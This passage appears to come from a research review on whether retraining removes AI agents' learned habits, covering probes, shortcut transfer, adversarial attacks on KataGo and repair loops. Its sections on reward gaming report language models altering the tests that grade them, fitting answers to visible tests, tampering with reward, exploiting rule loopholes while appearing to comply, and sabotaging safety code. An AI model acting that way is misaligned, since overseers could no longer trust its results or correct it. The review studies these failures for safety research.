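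A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. It can show that information remains after the behaviour has disappeared. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a language model so that it no longer reproduced a secret it had memorized, but a probe still detected the secret with a perfect score.

A probe gives less conclusive evidence about a habit. An agent that has learned when keys are useful still has to know where they are, so finding the keys' positions in its activations doesn't show whether it overvalues them. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that networks could represent a feature in detail but hardly use it.

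A more informative test would be to check whether the agent's estimate of future reward rises when it picks up a key it doesn't need. A rise would suggest that the agent still treats keys as valuable, even if it seldom goes out of its way to collect them. The estimate can be inconsistent with the policy, however, so this test works best alongside an ablation.

### Speed of relearning

Designers can also reward the old means again and measure how quickly the habit returns. If much of the habit has survived, the agent should relearn it faster than a comparison agent learns it for the first time.

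Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, combined relearning with probing and removing parts of the network. In their artificial tasks, fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added what they call a wrapper, a small change that made a capability seem to have disappeared. The model began using the capability again after only a few steps of fine-tuning on a task that needed it. The edited secret in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* also came back within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model had been edited.

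Retraining a model on the secret itself teaches the model that secret again, so some of the recovery could be new learning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a stricter test for knowledge that researchers have tried to erase from a language model. The test is to fine-tune the model on paragraphs about the same subject that don't contain the answers to the test questions. If the model can then answer those questions, the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

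A similar test could reward an agent for collecting spare keys in one kind of maze, then check whether it also collects them in another. The test would again need the comparison agent, since any agent might apply what it learned in the first kind of maze to the second.

Whether a habit is removed or only outweighed can depend on how long the corrective training lasted. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned a grammar with several levels of rules, then trained on data with some of the rules deleted. The networks quickly stopped using the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules took much longer to disappear. In between, the networks relearned most of the rules much faster than untrained networks learned them.

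After enough further training, this advantage remained only at the top level, and the networks relearned the lower-level rules more slowly than untrained networks learned them. Continued training can therefore come close to removing a habit that was at first only suppressed, at least in networks that predict sequences. A habit could appear largely intact in a relearning test run soon after it disappears but mostly gone in one run much later.

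## Does the effect reach means that never appeared in training?

An agent that has learned to leave spare keys alone may still pursue other means that no longer pay off. Designers can directly correct only the habits that their training levels expose, so it matters how far each correction spreads. It could spread to:

- new levels with the same means, such as an unfamiliar maze that also has spare keys
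- similar means, such as spare fuel cans in a game where each engine needs one can
- unrelated means, such as following a partner that used to lead the agent to the reward but no longer does

Most of the experiments described so far tested agents on new levels that involved the same means as in training. The 1% to 10% thresholds in small grid games, for example, come from testing agents on the same kind of mistake that their training levels had penalized. Much less is known about whether the effect extends to similar or unrelated means.

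### An experiment that would measure it

Researchers could build a game with eight means, each of which normally leads to reward, and train three groups of agents for the same number of steps. The control group would train only on ordinary levels. The second group would also train on levels where four of the means fail, and the third on levels where all eight fail. They would then test every agent on levels where one means fails, chosen from the four that never failed in the second group's training.

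Suppose the control agents pursue the useless means in 80% of these levels, the agents that saw four means fail do so in 60%, and those that saw all eight fail do so in 5%. Training on four means has then achieved

(80 − 60) / (80 − 5) ≈ 27%

of the improvement that direct training brings. A negative figure would mean that correcting some habits had made others worse.

Repeating the experiment with a different set of four means would show how much the result depends on which four were chosen. Some of the untouched means should resemble the corrected ones and some should not, so that the researchers can measure transfer to similar and dissimilar means separately. They also need to check that agents still use the untouched means when doing so helps, because an agent that had learned to ignore every object would pass the test but fail in ordinary levels.

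No published study seems to have run this experiment with reinforcement learning agents. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers and language models.

### Why a correction might spread, and why it might not

The best argument for broad transfer extends the earlier comparison of description lengths. Once enough different means fail, one general rule is shorter than a list of exceptions. Suppose each exception, such as "stop collecting keys once you have one for every chest", takes 50 bits to describe, and a general rule for working out whether an object will lead to more reward takes 600. The general rule is then shorter once 13 means fail. An agent that had learned it would also leave a useless object alone even if objects of that kind had always been useful in training. If this argument is right, designers should add many different kinds of failure rather than many examples of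 each.

The best argument against the effect reaching untouched means is that training corrects behaviour that loses reward, and pursuing those means never loses reward. An agent could learn to work out what helps and still rely on a stored habit wherever it has always succeeded. Even perfect optimization can leave such a habit in place, and a search for high-regret levels helps only if it can produce situations where the means fails. The agent might also learn an unintended general rule, such as ignoring whatever is plentiful.

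### Which similarities count

A correction can spread to similar means only if the network treats them as similar, and designers may not know which features the network uses. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line lay on its way to the gem.

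If designers then taught this agent that yellow lines no longer pay off, the agent might apply the lesson to yellow gems but not to red lines. Someone who thought of the goal as "lines" would expect the opposite. Designers also can't assume that colour always matters more, since shape generally had more influence in Brown and Young's mazes.

How far a lesson spreads can also depend on seemingly minor details of the training data. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box. On other questions, such as requests for gift advice, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When each training example began with a sentence stating the rule, the figure rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised it to 62.5%, which the researchers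 can't explain. The experiment trained the model to add a behaviour, so stating a reason to drop one might not have the same effect.

The same correction might also spread differently in models with different earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could still adopt different values.

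### Editing one feature of a text

Counterfactually augmented data is a related test that uses text. Someone edits a text just enough to change the correct answer, for example by adding "not" to a sentence. Most of the text stays the same, so a model can't get both versions right by relying on a feature they share. Kaushik and colleagues developed this approach in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020).

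Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), asked whether the benefit extends beyond the features that were edited. They sorted edits into six types, including negations, changes of quantifier and deletions. They then trained models on one type and tested them on both that type and others. They hypothesized that a model would learn only the features its training edits had changed.

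*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) summarizes a risk identified in earlier work, that a model may perform worse on new kinds of data if the edits leave out some of the features that should affect its answer. For example, a model trained only on negations could learn to look for "not" and ignore everything else that changes a sentence's meaning. Such edits teach a model what to use, while distinguishing levels mainly teach an agent what to stop pursuing, but too little variety could cause problems in both cases.

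### Correcting one shortcut can expose another

Image classifiers provide clearer evidence because researchers can control several misleading cues at once. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a set of images that a network has to sort into city cars and country cars. Each image also has a background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, each of these two cues matched the type of car 95% of the time.

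The researchers then tried to correct the network's reliance on one or both cues. The table shows the results of a method that balances the training data. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a cue doesn't match the car.

| Cues corrected | Accuracy on ordinary images | Background misleads | Object misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 |
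| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 |

Correcting for the object made a misleading background almost four times as damaging. Part of this might be because balancing the data can leave the network with fewer images to learn from. But three other methods also widened the gap for the uncorrected cue, by 1.2 to 2.4 times.

The side effects were much smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where networks had learned to associate a watermark with cardboard boxes. Li, Evtimov and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on images with randomly added watermarks, which reduced the accuracy lost to a watermark from 25.4 points to 5.8. How much the network relied on other shortcuts barely changed. The loss from changing the texture of images went from 69.4 points to 69.3, and the loss from changing the background went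 from 5.2 to 5.3. However, retraining only the last layer limited how much the network could change.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that tests usually check only for known shortcuts. A network could pass these tests by switching to a shortcut that nobody had thought to test for.

### How accuracy can fall without greater reliance

Accuracy can fall on images with one misleading cue even if the network relies on that cue no more than before. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a simple model in which the cues vote. If a cue is right in a fraction ρ of the training images, its strength is

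s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ))

A cue adds its strength to the score when it points to the correct answer and subtracts it when it misleads. The core, the feature that should decide the answer, also adds its strength. The network is right if the total is positive. Breaking the link between a cue and the answer makes ρ equal to 0.5, which reduces the cue's strength to 0.

In one of Alavi's examples, the core is right in 80% of training images and has a strength of 1.39. The three cues are right in 95%, 88% and 60% of the images and have strengths of 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41, respectively.

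| Links broken | Score when only cue 2 misleads | Score when all three cues mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 (right) | −3.96 (wrong) |
| Cue 1 | −0.20 (wrong) | −1.01 (wrong) |
| Cues 1 and 2 | 1.79 (right) | 0.98 (right) |

Breaking the link for cue 1 creates a new mistake because cue 1 had been outweighing cue 2, whose strength hasn't changed. When every cue misleads, the score rises at each step, and Alavi proves that worst-case accuracy in this model never falls as designers break more links. Partial correction can therefore be worthwhile even if it does not spread.

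This model can't test the argument for broad transfer because it gives each cue a separate weight and can't represent a general rule. A deep network might be able to represent one.

### The nearest thing to the full experiment

Alavi also trained deep networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with eight artificial cues, such as a tint or a border. The training broke the link between cue and animal for four cues and left the other four alone. On images where only the untouched cues were misleading, accuracy fell by 42.4 percentage points, averaged over five training runs. Of the 15 possible combinations of misleading cues among those four, accuracy fell significantly for 11 and rose significantly for none.

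Some of this fall probably came from the loss of helpful votes. But a fall of 42.4 points leaves average accuracy at 57.6% or less, while a network trained with all eight links broken reached 68.6% even on its worst combination. If the correction had spread fully to the other four cues, the partly corrected network should have done about as well. It didn't, so those cues must still have been misleading it.

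This is good evidence against automatic transfer, but the conditions were unfavourable to transfer. The animals were hard to recognize, and in a similar experiment with four cues, the animal alone allowed only about 73% accuracy. The untouched cues therefore gave the network useful information it couldn't easily get elsewhere. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that goes for the coin doesn't need a rule about running right. Eight cues may also be too few to make a general rule worth learning.

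The side effects were smaller when the network could recognize the subject well. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network pretrained on ImageNet classified birds in photographs with two misleading cues, the background and a watermark. Breaking the link between background and label lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% on the worst combination of cues.

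### Ways of gaming a reward

A language model can sometimes earn reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. If developers stop rewarding one such exploit, the model might stop using others too, or it might switch to them.

Cheating itself can spread to means that never appeared in training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and let them alter the code that checked their answers. One 7-billion-parameter model first learned from worked solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the check. It learned to tamper with the check, but on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, it mostly cheated by fitting its answers to the visible tests. Among its HumanEval solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38%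 afterwards.

The effects can extend beyond cheating. Khalifa and colleagues report that the Anthropic models that learned to cheat in a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code.

Removing one exploit does not necessarily remove the others. A model penalized for cheating in one task may learn only that cheating fails in that task, even though rewarding it there might have taught it that cheating works in general. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested this with a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious opportunities to game the reward. Training a model not to game the early tasks made it less likely to tamper with its own reward later, but did not eliminate the tampering.

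Khalifa and colleagues provide newer evidence that the effect transfers to similar means. They reduced the reward for cheating on the arithmetic puzzles during reinforcement learning. As they increased the penalty, cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a harder set of programming problems. Neither set was part of the training, and cheating on them took a different form from the one penalized.

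The correction was incomplete, though, since 15% is still five times the rate before training. Even with the largest penalty, a solution that cheated earned 0.25 while an honest failure earned nothing, so cheating was still rewarded. The penalty was also in place while the model was learning to cheat by reinforcement learning, so it may have prevented much of the habit from forming, which could be easier than removing an established one.

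Good behaviour on ordinary tasks doesn't always extend to harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computer tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and models with rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants. The models' training may have failed to carry over, or the harder tasks may have made honest solutions less attractive. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know which shortcuts the developers had trained each model to avoid.

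### Teaching general principles

The most favourable evidence for broad transfer comes from rewarding good behaviour across many situations instead of penalizing particular exploits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to a model's usual reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than one trained with the same amount of computation. In a stricter test, they trained these traits only in conversations about health, and the model also improved outside health, including on tests of deception and reward gaming.

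This shows that a lesson can spread to subjects and tasks outside its training. It's less clear whether the lesson would spread to an unrelated means. For example, honesty gives an agent a reason not to game a test, but no reason to leave a spare key alone. The experiment also didn't compare exploits that training had made unrewarding with exploits it hadn't changed.

Another attempt to teach general principles had much less effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well and another on the same number about systems that behaved badly. Both then went through reasoning training. The model trained on good examples did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the two scored similarly on most tests of conversation. When the models worked as agents, including on impossible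 coding tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat, neither differed significantly on average from a model that had seen no such documents. The models only read descriptions of good or bad behaviour, so these results are weak evidence about what direct rewards or penalties would do.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, combined documents with demonstrations. Their models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run, following a charter with seven rules. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the rules, and the models learned these almost perfectly. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had already trained on documents about the whole charter, and 19% of the time if it hadn't. Guessing among five ships would give about 20%, so the demonstrations alone seem to have taught it little or nothing about the other two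 rules.

Some of the documents contained examples of models following the two missing rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced these examples with descriptions, the documents helped less. So even the 53% depended partly on demonstrations of the right behaviour, though in a different form from the fine-tuning data.

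## Does retraining on each discovered failure come to an end?

Designers rarely know all of an agent's habits in advance, so they may have to correct them in rounds. They search for a situation where the agent fails, build training levels around it, retrain the agent and search again. The searcher can be a person, a program that picks levels with high regret, or an opponent trained to beat the agent. The loop ends when a thorough search finds no new failures.

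### What would make the loop end

Suppose each round of retraining finds and repairs one type of failure. The repair also removes g other types and introduces c new ones, so the number of types changes by c − g − 1. An agent that starts with 100 types needs 100 rounds to eliminate them all if g and c are both 0, but only 20 if g is 4 and c is 0. If every repair introduces one new type and removes no others, the agent still has 100 types after any number of rounds.

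The cycle of retraining is therefore most likely to end if there are few types of failure, and if repairs generalize and cause no new failures. These conditions may not hold. Correcting one shortcut in an image classifier can make another more damaging. In the experiment with questions from successive years, each round of training selected a policy that was good enough for that round but not for the next.

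Even if the list of failures is shrinking, clearing it can take a long time, because the last failures tend to be rare. A random search has to try about a million levels to find a failure that occurs in one level in a million.

### A blind spot in a Go program

The most thorough test of the loop is in the board game Go. Two players place stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beats KataGo with a strategy simple enough for a person to learn and use without a computer's help.

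In a cyclic attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but it doesn't respond to the danger in time.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that self-play is the likely cause. A program that plays only itself can learn a way to judge whether groups are safe that works in nearly all its games but fails for rings. KataGo is still trying to win, so this is a mistaken judgement rather than a proxy goal. The repair loop works the same way, and the reward is correct throughout because the winner of a game of Go is never in doubt.

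### Repairing KataGo by hand

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired networks. Each attacker could query the network it was playing but could not see its weights.

KataGo chooses a move by looking ahead, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. It plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits per move. The table shows results at 4,096 visits, including two from earlier work.

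| KataGo network | Attacker | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repairs | Original cyclic attacker | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained against this network | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65% |
| May 2024 | The attacker from the row above | 3% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 75% |

The last three rows show one full round of retraining and attack. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the attacker that had beaten the December network, and that attacker almost stopped winning. A new attacker then won three quarters of its games with another cyclic attack that used a larger ring.

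Training the last attacker took 293 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. It started from an earlier attacker, and the whole line of attackers took about 3,700 GPU-days. Training the May 2024 network took about 41,500, though only a small part of that went to the repairs.

The search also found a different type of failure. One attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing. Adding such positions to the training data reduced this attacker's wins to zero in 200 games.

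### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also automated the loop. In each round, they trained the defender on 82% self-play and 18% games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new defender. They did this nine times, starting from the undefended network of June 2022.

Each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained on, given enough search. It also beat all the earlier attackers, probably because the training data still included games against them. But these repairs didn't generalize. The ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

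Over nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282. Finding new attacks therefore took about 18 times as much compute as training defenses against known ones.

The researchers also trained two separate attackers that had never played the intermediate defenders. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The first used about 5% as much total computing as the final defender. The defence therefore protected the program when it searched deeply, but with less search the program was no harder to beat than before. At 256 visits, the first of these attackers was winning 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network.

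The repairs may also have weakened the defender's ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended network won 66% of games against the final defender.

A human player would see all nine attacks as variations on one idea, and anyone who could stop one could almost certainly stop the rest. The defenders had to learn each variation separately. The number of failure types therefore depends on how the agent generalizes, and a designer may see a single problem where the agent has hundreds to learn.

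A round in which the attacker does poorly can also wrongly suggest that the loop has ended. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their defenders, but the ninth attacker later beat those same defenders, so the earlier searches had probably got stuck.

### Changing the network instead

KataGo's convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained cyclic attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

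Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). Their network reduced the success rate of the cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test used 24 games by the original attacker, so the result is comparable to KataGo's good results against attacks it had already trained on. An attacker trained against the new network would be a much harder test.

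Tseng and colleagues think retraining on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, since defending against a fixed attack takes few resources. They think the priority is to find varied attacks using fewer resources. Their own resources allowed only nine rounds of retraining.

### Closing loopholes one at a time

In Go, the agent gains nothing from its blind spot. Retraining on each failure is harder to finish when failures earn reward, because training then pushes the agent towards those that remain. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, using 72 simulated sets of rules, such as regulations and contracts. A language model read the rules and a scoring system, then wrote a plan. A second model simulated the outcome and calculated the score.

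Whenever a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the system added a rule against it to the model's instructions. Reinforcement learning then continued, and plans that broke the new rule earned no reward.

Thirty-two of the rule sets came from real regulations, with historical amendments removed. Another 20 contained loopholes planted by the researchers, and the last 20 placed those same loopholes in invented worlds. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found. The prompted model was given the same growing list of rules as the trained one, but its weights didn't change. The third method generated all its plans at once, with no new rules added between plans.

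| Rule sets | Reinforcement learning | Prompting with the new rules | One large sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, with amendments removed | 61.3% | 42.8% | 53.8% |
| Planted loopholes | 52.0% | 46.5% | 44.2% |
| Planted loopholes in invented worlds | 52.1% | 50.9% | 60.6% |

Training beat prompting by 18 percentage points on the real rules, but by only 5 and 1 on the two planted sets. In the invented worlds, one large sample did better than training. Liu, Mou and colleagues explain that a planted set has one main weakness, so little is left to discover once the model has found it. Real rules have several interacting weaknesses, and the trained model kept adapting as each one closed. A repair loop tested only on planted failures could therefore seem to finish much sooner than it would in practice.

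The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the real rule sets, and the model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. It kept finding new ones, but its best scores mostly came early, so later exploits tended to be worth less. Many of the new rules banned only the wording or visible form of an exploit, so later plans often used the same underlying mechanism while appearing to comply.

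Closing loopholes in this way may even have taught the model to look for them. A model trained only on the real rule sets found more of the planted loopholes than models trained on the planted sets, with the largest gap over 15 points. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by 20 delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed how many the model eventually found.

These results rely on language models to simulate outcomes and to decide whether two loopholes are the same, so the exact counts are uncertain. They also come from a setting where the reward function still rewarded every loophole that nobody had closed. An agent that gets the correct reward in every level has no such incentive to replace one bad habit with another.

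### When gaming returns during training

A behaviour can also disappear and come back within a single training run. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming problems. The models could access and alter the tests that graded their answers, though nobody told them to alter them.

Both models tried altering the tests from the start and mostly failed, because their own solutions couldn't pass the tests they had written. After about 10 training steps, they started solving the problems honestly. They weren't good enough to earn much reward that way, and after about 25 steps they went back to altering the tests, now with a method that worked. Each model followed this pattern in all five repetitions.

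Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to altering the tests because honest solutions rarely earned reward. On easier problems, the stronger model kept solving them honestly, but the weaker one still went back. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to altering the tests.

Designers who had stopped checking at step 20 would have concluded that the behaviour was gone. The result also suggests that levels where a means fails should offer another route to reward that the agent can already sometimes manage.

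To reduce the gaming, Wu and Tang compared a model's activations on pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker took a shortcut. They used the average difference as a "shortcut" direction and, during training, reduced the reward for attempts that scored above average along it. The table compares this with other methods. "Gaming" is how often a model altered the tests when it had access to them after training, and "solved" is how many problems it solved without access.

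| Training | Phi-4-mini: gaming | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: gaming | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the tests, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction suppressed as the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language model acting as judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty based on the shortcut direction | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
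| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The penalty based on the shortcut direction was the best remedy, but keeping the tests out of reach during training worked much better. The sentence pairs had nothing to do with programming, so the same penalty might discourage exploits that nobody has found yet. That would help end the loop, but the experiment included only one kind of exploit.

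### Estimating what is left

If the loop hasn't ended, designers can still estimate how much it has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of failure types that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ (types seen once) / (all failures found)

If designers have found 200 failures, and 12 types occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be a new type is 12/200 = 6%. This is because if you compare each failure with the other 199, exactly 12 of the 200 are of a type that doesn't appear among the others.

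Suppose the agent fails in one episode in 1,000. Failures of an unseen type then occur in about 0.001 × 0.06 of episodes, or 6 in 100,000. This failure rate would remain if designers repaired every known type perfectly and caused no new failures. We can't tell from the estimate whether these failures belong to one type or to hundreds, or how serious they are. The estimate is also rough when few types have been seen once. Seven such types would have given 3.5% instead of 6%, and 17 would have given 8.5%.

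The estimate depends on what counts as a type. It would be 0% if all nine attackers in the Go experiment were classed as cyclic, because no type would have occurred exactly once, and 100% if each attacker counted as its own type. For this purpose, two failures should belong to the same type only if training on one also fixes the other.

The estimate assumes that every failure, including the next one, is an independent draw from the same distribution. An adversary breaks this assumption by looking for whatever still works. Rings that KataGo misjudges could be so rare in ordinary games that the estimate is close to zero, yet an attacker could still produce one in nearly every game. A search program that makes variants of its earlier finds also breaks the assumption, because it finds the same types repeatedly, which makes the estimate too low.

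Retraining changes the distribution of failures. The 200 failures came from the old agent, and the new one may have lost some of them and gained others. Designers should therefore freeze the retrained agent, collect new failures from the situations it will face in use, and start the count again.

### Does automation make the loop affordable?

A retraining loop that takes too many resources today might become practical if most of it were automated. In the Go experiment, nine rounds took about 5,400 GPU-days. If finding attacks had taken one-eighteenth of the compute, the same total would have covered about 86 rounds. It is unknown whether 86 rounds would have been enough, and more efficient searches would also help real attackers.

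Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, automated the search for ways to train failures out of language models. They gave teams of five AI agents a known failure, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and several standard tests that measured it. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, read the other agents' results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

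The best methods reduced all ten failures studied. On the seven where experienced researchers had also proposed methods, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a team of five working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computing for training. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

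This automates the repair, which was already the easy part in Go. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test. They propose training models to forecast such failures and writing programs that turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. Automated auditing tools already do some of the searching by holding long conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. Failures that appear only after days of independent work will remain slow to find, because each attempt takes days.

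### Failures used for training can't serve as a test

Once designers have trained an agent on a failure, its success in the same situation shows only that the training worked. The final Go defender beat almost every attacker it had trained against, so a score based on those attackers would have made the problem look nearly solved.

Designers can set some failures aside and never train on them. Holding out whole types of failure, or failures found by a different method, is better than holding out a random selection, which would leave near copies of the held-out failures in the training set. The two separate Go attackers served this purpose because they had no access to the earlier defenders.

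A held-out test also loses value when designers use its results to make choices. If they train 20 versions of an agent and keep the one with the best held-out score, part of that score is luck. Chen and colleagues used one hidden test to choose among the leading methods, then evaluated the chosen method with an audit that had played no part in the choice. The precaution was necessary because some of their agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score.

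Holding failures back from training leaves known problems uncorrected, at least until the test is over. Designers can limit this drawback by running a new search after each round of retraining and recording how often the agent fails before training on anything the search finds. A weak search could miss failures, so designers should also run it on an agent with a known weakness to check that it finds the weakness.

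## Can an agent learn to drop a failing strategy on its own?

The methods described so far correct a habit by changing the network's weights. Designers can instead train an agent to detect mid-task that its strategy has stopped earning reward and to try another. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent trains on many tasks whose rewards differ or shift, and it keeps a memory of its recent actions and rewards. After training, it can adapt to a new task without changing its weights.

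### How the training works

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, introduced closely related versions of the method in the same month. Both used a recurrent neural network, which passes a set of numbers from each step to the next as a memory. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a task at random and clears the network's memory.
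2. The network chooses an action. Its next input includes that action and the reward that followed.
3. This continues until the task ends. A task can include several attempts, and the memory carries over from one attempt to the next.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the whole task.

Many experiments use bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The best arm varies from task to task, so a network that always chose the same one would do badly. A network earns more by trying several arms, remembering the results and settling on the best. Training therefore produces a second learning process that works through the network's memory.

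Duan and colleagues' network earned 83.5 rewards on average with 10 arms and 100 choices. Random choices earned 49.9, and the Gittins index, which is provably optimal for a closely related problem, earned 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 choices, the network earned 438.9, less than the index's 463.7. The same network matched the index when it was trained to imitate the index's choices, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not the network's design.

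### How many losses should it take?

Suppose one arm pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and there is a 5% chance after each choice that they swap. An ideal learner keeps track of b, the probability that its current arm is the good one. After each result, it updates b by Bayes' rule and then allows for a swap:

b′ = b × P(result | good arm) / [b × P(result | good arm) + (1 − b) × P(result | bad arm)]

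next b = 0.95 × b′ + 0.05 × (1 − b′)

After a long run of wins, b settles at 0.9345. One loss then gives

b′ = (0.9345 × 0.2) / (0.9345 × 0.2 + 0.0655 × 0.8) ≈ 0.781

next b = 0.95 × 0.781 + 0.05 × 0.219 ≈ 0.75.

A second loss lowers b to 0.44. The other arm is now more likely to be the good one, so the learner switches. The table shows how the number of losses before a switch depends on how often the arms swap.

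| Chance of a swap after each choice | Belief before any loss | After one loss | After two | After three | Losses before switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.46 | – | – | 1 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | – | 2 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 3 |
| Never | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 5 |

In the last row, the belief has no ceiling below 1, and the learner reaches 0.999 once it has five more wins than losses. After 40 wins and 10 losses, it would take 30 losses in a row to bring its belief back to one half. If the arms then swapped, contrary to what the learner had been led to expect, it would stay with the failing arm for about 50 more choices.

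According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a fully trained RL² network behaves like the ideal learner for the tasks it trained on. It therefore behaves as if payoffs change as often as they did in training. If payoffs never shift in training, persisting through a run of losses is the right policy there, and training doesn't push the network to learn any other. Designers who want an agent to abandon failing strategies quickly have to train it on tasks where strategies fail about as often as they will in use.

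### Networks that adjust to the rate of change

A network can also learn to set its own learning rate, which is how far one result moves the estimate of an arm's value. In one of Wang and colleagues' 2016 experiments, the payoffs of two arms jumped often in some tasks and rarely in others, and the rewards were the only clue to which kind of task it was. The trained network lost less reward than a standard learning rule, even when the researchers gave that rule the best fixed learning rate. Judging by its choices, the network used a higher rate in tasks with frequent jumps.

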